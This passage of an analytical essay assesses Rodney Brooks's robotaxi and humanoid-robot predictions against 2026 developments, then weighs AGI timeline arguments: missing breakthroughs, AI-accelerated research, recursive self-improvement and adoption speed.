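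The verdict on 50 cities was premature, because Waymo, Google's sister company, was growing faster than Brooks expected. He thought it would go from five cities in 2025 to ten in 2026, and he couldn't see it growing fivefold in 2027. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities at the start of September, and by late October Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas. If it tripled again in 2027, it would be in 45, and some metropolitan areas contain more than one of the 100 biggest cities, as the Bay Area does with San Francisco and San Jose.

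Brooks hadn't heard of any plan by Waymo to grow that fast, so he will probably still turn out to be right. But he reached his conclusion 16 months before the outcome could be known.

### Has Brooks already lost the 2032 prediction?

Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. He still counts the prediction as open.

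Brooks's main objection is that three groups of people help the driverless cars. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff give instructions to stuck cars, and gig workers using an app called Honk earn about $20 for jobs like closing a door that a passenger left open. He points out that a human taxi driver does all of this alone.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars could depend on remote staff. Cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions. In a statement that Brooks quotes, Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but "may occasionally request a confirmation check". The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that some cars had to wait for answers. Waymo said the checks were a precaution from its early days and that it was changing the software to make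 the cars act more decisively.

Brooks thinks this confirms that the cars weren't really driving themselves. It also suggests that Waymo has far fewer remote staff than cars, because a company with one operator per car wouldn't have had a backlog. Brooks accepts that the staff don't steer. They give high-level instructions, such as telling a car to ignore a dead signal or turn left instead of right.

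Nobody outside Waymo knows how often this happens. Brooks says that robotaxi companies don't advertise the rate and that "it is believed to be every few miles", but he gives no source for that estimate. Cruise, a competitor that General Motors has since closed, admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time.

His other objection is that Waymo's riders can't choose just any pick-up point. On about two dozen rides in San Francisco in 2025, Waymo chose where to collect him and rarely dropped him at his door. He also describes a Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a pallet sticking out, outside his house. Each time, he walked at the car to make it back up. He infers that it left only after a remote worker had directed it which way to turn.

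These are fair complaints about the service, but most people would call a car a driverless taxi if it has nobody in the driver's seat and takes them from near their home to near their destination. By that definition, Brooks's prediction has failed. He also applies two standards. In August he agreed to count services with remote operators for the 50-city prediction, but he left the 2032 prediction open, although it would have failed if he had counted them there too.

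If he wants to keep the strict reading, he should say how rarely a car must need help to satisfy it. He contrasts Waymo's cars with the warehouse robots his own company sells, which have no remote operators. But any worker nearby can grab even those robots and send them somewhere else.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported over 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In California, the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) notes that nearly half of the company's miles now carry no passenger. Human taxis also drive empty between fares, but every empty mile adds to the cost of a service that is supposed to be cheaper because it has no driver.

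Waymo's own safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026. They show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% rarer. Waymo chose the method of comparison, but the difference is too large for a moderate bias to explain.

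A driverless car can have few crashes overall and still handle an unusual situation badly. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from freeways, calling its driving there an immediate threat to public safety. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market, as Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports. It had already pulled back from freeways in May.

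### Musk's dates

Elon Musk has promised much faster progress than Brooks expected on robotaxis and Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. The table lists promises whose deadlines have passed.

| Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Optimus robots for Tesla's own factories | End of 2025 | A few hundred by mid-2025, according to a press report |
| Customers' own cars driving unsupervised in some areas (July 2025) | End of 2025 | Missed, now planned for the second quarter of 2027 |
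| 500 robotaxis in Austin (October 2025) | End of 2025 | Musk cut the target to about 60 in November |
| Robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston | End of 2025 | In none of them, according to Brooks |
| Optimus production at Tesla's Fremont factory (April 2026) | July or August 2026 | Not started by mid-July, under way by October |

Tesla also changed its promise. Customers' cars will drive unsupervised only if they join Tesla's Robotaxi network, and only in the areas it serves, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027*. In October 2026 the network covered parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads, and all of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had safety drivers.

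Yet Tesla has made progress. On 3 September it began giving rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports that Texas had authorised 449 Cybercabs and 362 Model Ys to operate without a driver, and that Tesla's unsupervised miles had grown eightfold in a quarter to nearly two million, though Waymo covers that distance in about four days.

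Tesla's two million miles are just enough for a rough safety comparison. Over that distance, its cars would have had seven or eight injury crashes if they crashed as often as the human drivers in Waymo's data, and one or two if they crashed as often as Waymo's cars. Tesla's routes are slower, which should make its result look better, so even a good result would need to be interpreted cautiously.

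Brooks was too dismissive of Tesla's car without a steering wheel. In January 2026 he wrote that it was "years away from any realistic deployment", which might never happen, but eight months later it was carrying paying passengers. He could argue that a few hundred cars on slow streets aren't a realistic deployment, but that would be a much weaker claim than his original one.

Tesla still makes ambitious forecasts. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its self-driving work, said on a call in October that he saw a clear path to millions of vehicles in the coming months, wherever regulators allow them. One million would be more than 1,200 times the fleet Texas had authorised. He also said the main obstacles were still technical and might become mostly regulatory in the first half of 2027. Musk expected robotaxis to start affecting Tesla's results in the second quarter of 2027.

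Optimus is further behind. Musk said in January 2026 that the robots were "not in usage in our factories in a material way". By October, Tesla had started making the first production units, and Musk was promising deliveries to other companies at the end of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). He acknowledged unsolved problems with the robot's design, reliability and AI. Tesla aims to make a million robots a year on each production line, a rate Musk said would take at least another year to reach.

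### What robots can do now

In their February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain rated the best autonomous robot for each of 14 tasks, whatever its shape.

| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility, underwater inspection |
| Pilot use | Delivering food, transporting people inside buildings |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
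| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. A robot can make up for some of this by working longer hours. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work, close to a full shift, but at a tenth of human speed it does only two hours.

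Reliability varied more. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that the best warehouse systems succeed over 99% of the time. One is Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that can pick up a book or a bag of sweets at close to human speed. A DYNA Robotics laundry robot folded napkins for 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, and the company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for paying customers in three months. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts, but 75% of the time with harder clothes such as jeans.

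DYNA's towels are much alike, but clothes in a home differ in shape and fabric, and some come out of the dryer inside out. One robot took about 20 times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck, and Physical Intelligence had the best results on it. One of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and another tidied new homes after training on data from about 104 others. The tidying robot often failed on its first try. These results are better than one would expect from Brooks's account of homes that are really "movie sets", but his home-robot prediction also requires a robot to handle steps.

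Robot navigation was ahead of object handling because small errors matter less in navigation. A robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room, but it can't pick up a glass. This also helps explain why driverless taxis arrived before Brooks expected, while no robots for the home or elder care have yet arrived earlier than he predicted.

### Humanoids at work

Figure's pilot at a BMW factory in South Carolina is one of the best-documented humanoid deployments, though most of the numbers come from Figure. Over 11 months, its robot worked more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, according to Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* (2026). The robot had to place each part to within five millimetres, and Figure reported that it did so more than 99% of the time.

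Figure says the robot worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays. At that rate, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 weeks of work, about half of the pilot. This fits Fortune's April 2025 report. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had claimed in February that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW, but a BMW spokesperson told the magazine that only one robot worked at a time, and that until sometime in March it had only practised outside production hours.

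So Adcock exaggerated, but by the end of the pilot the robot had done months of real work. BMW then gave a newer Figure robot a different job at the same factory and planned to use humanoids in Leipzig from summer 2026. A disappointed customer would probably have stopped after the pilot, although BMW may also have been paying for experience with the technology.

Agility Robotics reports that its humanoid, Digit, has operated for over 65,000 hours at nine customers' sites, 52 times Figure's total at BMW. Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at the logistics company GXO by April 2026, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026), a market-research page. Moving boxes is useful work that needs little dexterity.

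In January 2026, Brooks listed the lack of "any practical work" among the reasons to doubt humanoid companies' promises. Agility's and Figure's records contradict that claim. His broader doubt is better supported, because the industry is promising general helpers, while both companies' robots do a few repetitive jobs in places arranged for them.

Companies often rely on remote operators to run robots in homes. Brooks says that humanoid makers' current plans for customers' homes all involve teleoperation. 1X sells its Neo robot for $20,000, or $500 a month. Rivière and Denain thought the company's video of a robot watering plants didn't show autonomous work. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, but human operators had to take over in many unusual cases.

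One Waymo remote-assistance worker can help many cars, because each car needs only an occasional instruction, but someone teleoperating a home robot to fold laundry is busy until the laundry is done. Teleoperation therefore saves the customer time but doesn't reduce the labour needed. It also produces training data, so a company might accept losses on it for a while.

Chinese companies sell the most humanoid robots. Unitree shipped about 5,500 in 2025 and is aiming for 10,000 to 20,000 in 2026, at prices starting around $16,000. Shipment figures don't measure how many robots do productive work. The examples in Epoch AI's review are mostly demonstrations, such as a Unitree robot that spilled some water on the floor while watering plants, and another that walked through snow at −47°C. The clearest industrial use in China is at the battery maker CATL, whose humanoids plug connectors into battery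 packs.

Brooks mentions a humanoid company's chief executive who said that 10% of US households would have a humanoid robot by 2030, or about 13 million robots. That looks out of reach. Even if Unitree doubled its shipments every year from 2025, it would have sold only about 350,000 robots by the end of 2030, and not all of those would go to American homes.

### Brooks's forecasts to 2036

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, published in spring 2025, Brooks made forecasts that run to 1 January 2036. They cover quantum computers, driverless cars, neural networks, language models and humanoids, and some are much easier to test than others.

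On driverless cars, he says that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether the technology succeeds in the US and that "no one else matters". Tesla could prove him wrong by running a large unsupervised service in many cities, particularly if the service kept growing after Waymo or Zoox gave up. He also says that how often humans intervene will determine profitability. Outsiders could check this only if the companies published the rate. A company that made good profits while its cars still needed human help every few miles would be evidence against this claim.

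He expects researchers to find promising alternatives to today's neural networks, but he expects no clear winner by 2036. This forecast would be wrong if one new design replaced the current ones across the industry before then.

He predicts that good language-model products will depend on models that can explain which data led to which outputs, with a lot of machinery around them to keep them under control. He already looks right about the machinery, since coding agents depend on a harness. The need for explanation looks doubtful, because programmers pay for coding agents that can't trace an answer back to particular training data.

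He forecasts that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He adds that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so he could claim success with almost any result short of a human hand. His complaints about today's demonstrations suggest a fairer test. He says people can grasp things they can't see and handle several small objects at once in one hand. If a company sold a robot before 2036 that did both reliably in customers' workplaces, at near human speed, he should concede that his forecast was wrong.

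He also predicts that walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to be close to people "without new types of mechanical systems". One reason is that safety standards require industrial robots to have an emergency stop, and cutting the power to a balancing robot can make it fall on someone. Many companies are building lighter humanoids, which do less damage when they fall but can't carry much or support an elderly person.

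The first test may come from a version of Digit that Agility was planning for about late 2027, which would work without a safety fence. Brooks would be wrong if regulators approved a full-sized walking robot of the present design to work beside people, and right if Agility needed a new kind of leg to get that approval.

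## If something is missing, does that mean general intelligence is far off?

A critic who shows that scaled-up language models would still lack a necessary ability hasn't shown how long it will take to supply it. To conclude that AGI is decades away, the critic also has to argue that the missing ideas will come slowly. In the Cybernews survey, at least 19 of the 103 researchers evidently rejected that second claim, since they thought both that current methods fall short and that AGI already exists or is at most five years away.

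### Four insiders, four dates

Several of the best-known people in the industry agree that AGI probably needs new ideas, but they don't agree about when to expect it.

| Speaker | Date of statement | When AGI will arrive | What the speaker means by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | In "5 to 20" years | A system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | In about a decade | A system that does any economically valuable task at least as well as a person |
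| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | July 2025 | About a 50% chance by 2030 | A system that matches all the cognitive functions of the brain |
| Sam Altman | March 2026 | No date | No definition |

Sutskever and Karpathy were speaking to Dwarkesh Patel, and Hassabis to Lex Fridman. Hassabis said later in 2025 that he suspected AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs, though scaling might be enough. His definition of AGI is about as demanding as Karpathy's, so definitions can't explain why his date is several years earlier. Karpathy said his estimate came from a feeling, after about 15 years in the field, for how long hard problems take.

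Altman's remark about "another new architecture" says even less about timing. Marcus calls it a "significant retrenchment", since Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier to know how to build AGI. But in the same remark Altman suggested using AI to look for the breakthrough, so he may expect to find it soon. OpenAI does have a dated goal, an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

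### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 20% chance that scaling suffices, and that if it does, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years. If scaling doesn't suffice, AGI needs one breakthrough, which could come at any time and takes 15 years on average. The chance of it coming within ten years is then 1 − e^(−10/15), or 49%.

- Scaling suffices and AGI arrives in time: 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%.
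- Scaling doesn't suffice, but the breakthrough comes in time: 0.8 × 0.49 = 39%.

The total is 55%, so someone who is 80% sure that scaling will fail can still think AGI is more likely than not within ten years. If AGI needs two such breakthroughs, and nobody can start on the second before finding the first, the total falls to 28%.

| Average wait for each breakthrough | One needed | Two needed, in sequence |
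|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 39% | 20% |
| 15 years | 55% | 28% |
| 7.5 years | 75% | 47% |
| 5 years | 85% | 64% |

The answer depends far more on how long any missing breakthrough takes than on whether scaling is enough. If one breakthrough is needed and the average wait is 15 years, cutting the chance that scaling suffices from 20% to 5% lowers the total chance of general intelligence only from 55% to 50%.

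The model leaves out development time. If engineers needed three years to turn the breakthrough into AGI, the 55% would fall to 46%. The model also assumes progress comes from a few big discoveries. *From AGI to ASI* attributes most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements rather than to breakthroughs like the transformer. If the missing ability can also come from small improvements, counting breakthroughs is the wrong way to forecast it.

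### How often do new paradigms come along?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate how long the next big advance will take. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Transformers have been the leading design for nine years, so the median wait for an equally big advance is another nine years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years.

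The usual formula puts the chance that a design a years old lasts another t years at a/(a + t). The chance that it is replaced reaches 25% when t is a third of a, which is three years for transformers and a little over five for deep learning. Alexander points out that these dates are about as early as those given by people who think language models will reach general intelligence without another such advance. By the same formula, the chance within ten years is 53% for an advance like transformers and 38% for one like deep learning.

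The weak point is that the next big advance may not be the one AGI needs. None of the advances on Alexander's list of landmarks was enough alone. The list also has a 43-year gap between multi-layer networks in 1967 and deep learning in 2010, though far fewer people were working on neural networks then. Altman's comparison also implies a longer wait. He expects a gain as large as the step from LSTMs, an earlier kind of network, to transformers, which were invented 20 years later.

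Alexander argues more convincingly that laboratories could use a new design soon after its discovery. Transformers took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to build up to large training runs. They now have the computers, so a laboratory could train a large model on a new design almost at once. He also expects laboratories to have several proposals ready if scaling stops working, and the delay to last only "a few months". That estimate seems too confident, because researchers have proposed alternatives to transformers for years, and nobody can tell in advance whether one of them supplies what Sutskever or LeCun thinks is missing.

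### Could AI find the missing ideas?

The strongest reason to expect general intelligence soon is that AI systems now do some AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that many AI researchers' work consists of tasks that take a person a few hours (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*), and models can already do many tasks of that length. Clark also co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, among others, on what would follow if AI did all AI research. Companies could run many copies of the system at once, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the leading models, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The paper also says that hardware shortages, tasks that are hard to automate or diminishing returns could prevent this.

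Anthropic has published the most figures on how far this has gone:

- Output of code per person had grown eightfold by 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.
- Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, with people giving only general direction. InfoCom puts the share in March at 1%. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.
- Claude completed none of the work with full autonomy.

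The last figure comes from Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* A timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives "20XX?" as the date for the stage when models build their own successors.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is based on results rather than activity. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. Model progress therefore sped up much less than the eightfold increase in code or the twelvefold speed-up estimated by staff might suggest.

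Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, defended the cuts by saying a full account would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. It found no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but Infobae notes that METR had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

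Naam's case against the benchmarks, published in September, rested partly on data from OpenAI. Without human help, the company's models finished 86% of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Based on GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores, Naam would have expected that success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up. METR's study weakens this point, because the acceleration is hard to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have missed it. Zvi's suggestion that full automation may be less than a year away comes from what he calls "a naive extrapolation".

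### When would the speed-up sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or more computing power. They multiply three quantities:

1. The percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort.
2. The percentage gain in effective research effort from 1% better AI.
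3. The percentage improvement in AI from 1% better algorithmic efficiency.

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a proportionally larger one. If it is below 1, the acceleration fades unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

The threshold is a 15% rise in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would double productivity about every five points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has risen about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, a rate that would double it about every eight points, and that the rate has been increasing lately. Their estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. METR's 2025 trial showed that programmers can badly overestimate this, so the true figure could be lower.

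Naam thinks the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures of 15% and 9% imply that 1.7 times would be enough. Both estimates are rough, and a gap of that size means nobody has measured the loop well. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the pace of progress is a poor guide to the loop's strength, because feedback can become strong enough to sustain itself before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can also be fast for other reasons. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that an acceleration might fizzle out for several reasons, but that there was no overwhelming evidence for any of them.

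Much bolder results depend on assuming full automation. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The infinite growth is a property of the equations, and the simulation provides little evidence about whether AI can reach full automation.

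But AI could shorten the wait for a missing idea even without an intelligence explosion. In the invented example, doubling the pace of discovery halves the average wait to 7.5 years and raises the chance of AGI within a decade from 55% to 75%. This holds only if AI speeds up the search for new learning methods as much as the rest of the work.

AI could well be unable to help find the idea that critics say is missing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with new architectures. The easy improvements can also run out. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed. AI might therefore produce a burst of progress that stops when only the problems it can't help with remain.

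According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Patel thinks AI research is more like mathematics. He argues that in both, a system can get a long way by persistently trying easy ideas, and models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem within a few years. The comparison has a weakness, because Lean can reject a bad proof quickly, but testing a new way of learning requires training models with it. A million automated researchers would have to share the same computers to do that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

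It also matters which ability is missing. If models lack lasting memory, as Karpathy says, a research agent can manage fairly well with notes, because research already leaves a written record. If models generalise poorly, as Sutskever says, they should do worst on research unlike anything in their training. METR's finding in November that none of the AI evaluations proposed by models was useful fits Sutskever's view. Still, people can supply some of the judgment. Levent Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and Claude did much of the rest. People and models who divide the work in a similar way might find a new learning method sooner than people would alone.

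### Does slow adoption matter?

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, first using those products and slowly reorganising work around them. They give the example of electricity, where factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned the buildings and the way people worked in them. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model likewise has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and a more capable model doesn't remove those steps.

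Narayanan restated the case, with an exception, at a conference in July 2026. He said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement" (AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026)). Even then, he doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Data on firms in 2026 mostly support him. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau data reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that rate, it would take almost five more years for half of all firms to use AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

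Revenue growth is harder to reconcile with the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion a year by July, which is still under 0.1% of world output, so it doesn't refute the claim that economic effects are small. But if that revenue tripled every year, it would pass 1% in a little over two years, which is quick compared with electricity. It may not keep growing that fast. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, attributes the recent acceleration to Anthropic and expects the company's growth to slow towards the industry average now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

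The adoption argument concerns the effects of AI, so it can't show that AGI is far off unless the definition of AGI requires widespread use. Adoption could still affect the date indirectly, because customers' money pays for chips and experiments. If companies stop finding profitable uses, laboratories will have less to spend on looking for whatever is missing.

### What forecasters currently expect

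| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system passes a chat test, a language test and a school mathematics test, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | One system passes harder tests of the same kind and also assembles a model car with a robot | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers (2023) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
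| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist by 2100. Their median date of 2050 applies only if it does, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an overall median later than that.

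The two AI Impacts dates differ by 69 years, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Much of the gap must come from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to the deployment that automating all labour also requires, but the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible and to ignore adoption. The answers are also three years old, and the median date for a machine that can do every task was already 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. A particular year from a survey like this therefore doesn't deserve much weight.

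The AI Futures Project forecasts a different milestone, superintelligence. Naam reports that the team still expects roughly the future described in *AI 2027*, although it estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, a three-year scenario starting in April 2025 would end in late 2029. Metaculus forecasters could agree with most of this scenario and still expect their "first general AI system" in 2032, because that question can't resolve until a robot has assembled a model car.

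In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that laboratories could expand reinforcement learning quickly because they had spent so little on it before, but that they have largely used up this one-off advantage. After that, they can expand it only as fast as their total budgets grow.

If Ord is right, this matters most for people who expect scaling alone to produce AGI. In the invented example, suppose the slowdown halves their chance of success within ten years, from 80% to 40%. The overall chance then falls from 55% to 47%, because most of it came from the chance of a breakthrough. A slowdown in computation would probably delay breakthroughs as well. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training computation is the best current evidence against a general slowdown, but it covers one company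 and one year. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have historically also depended on growing computation.
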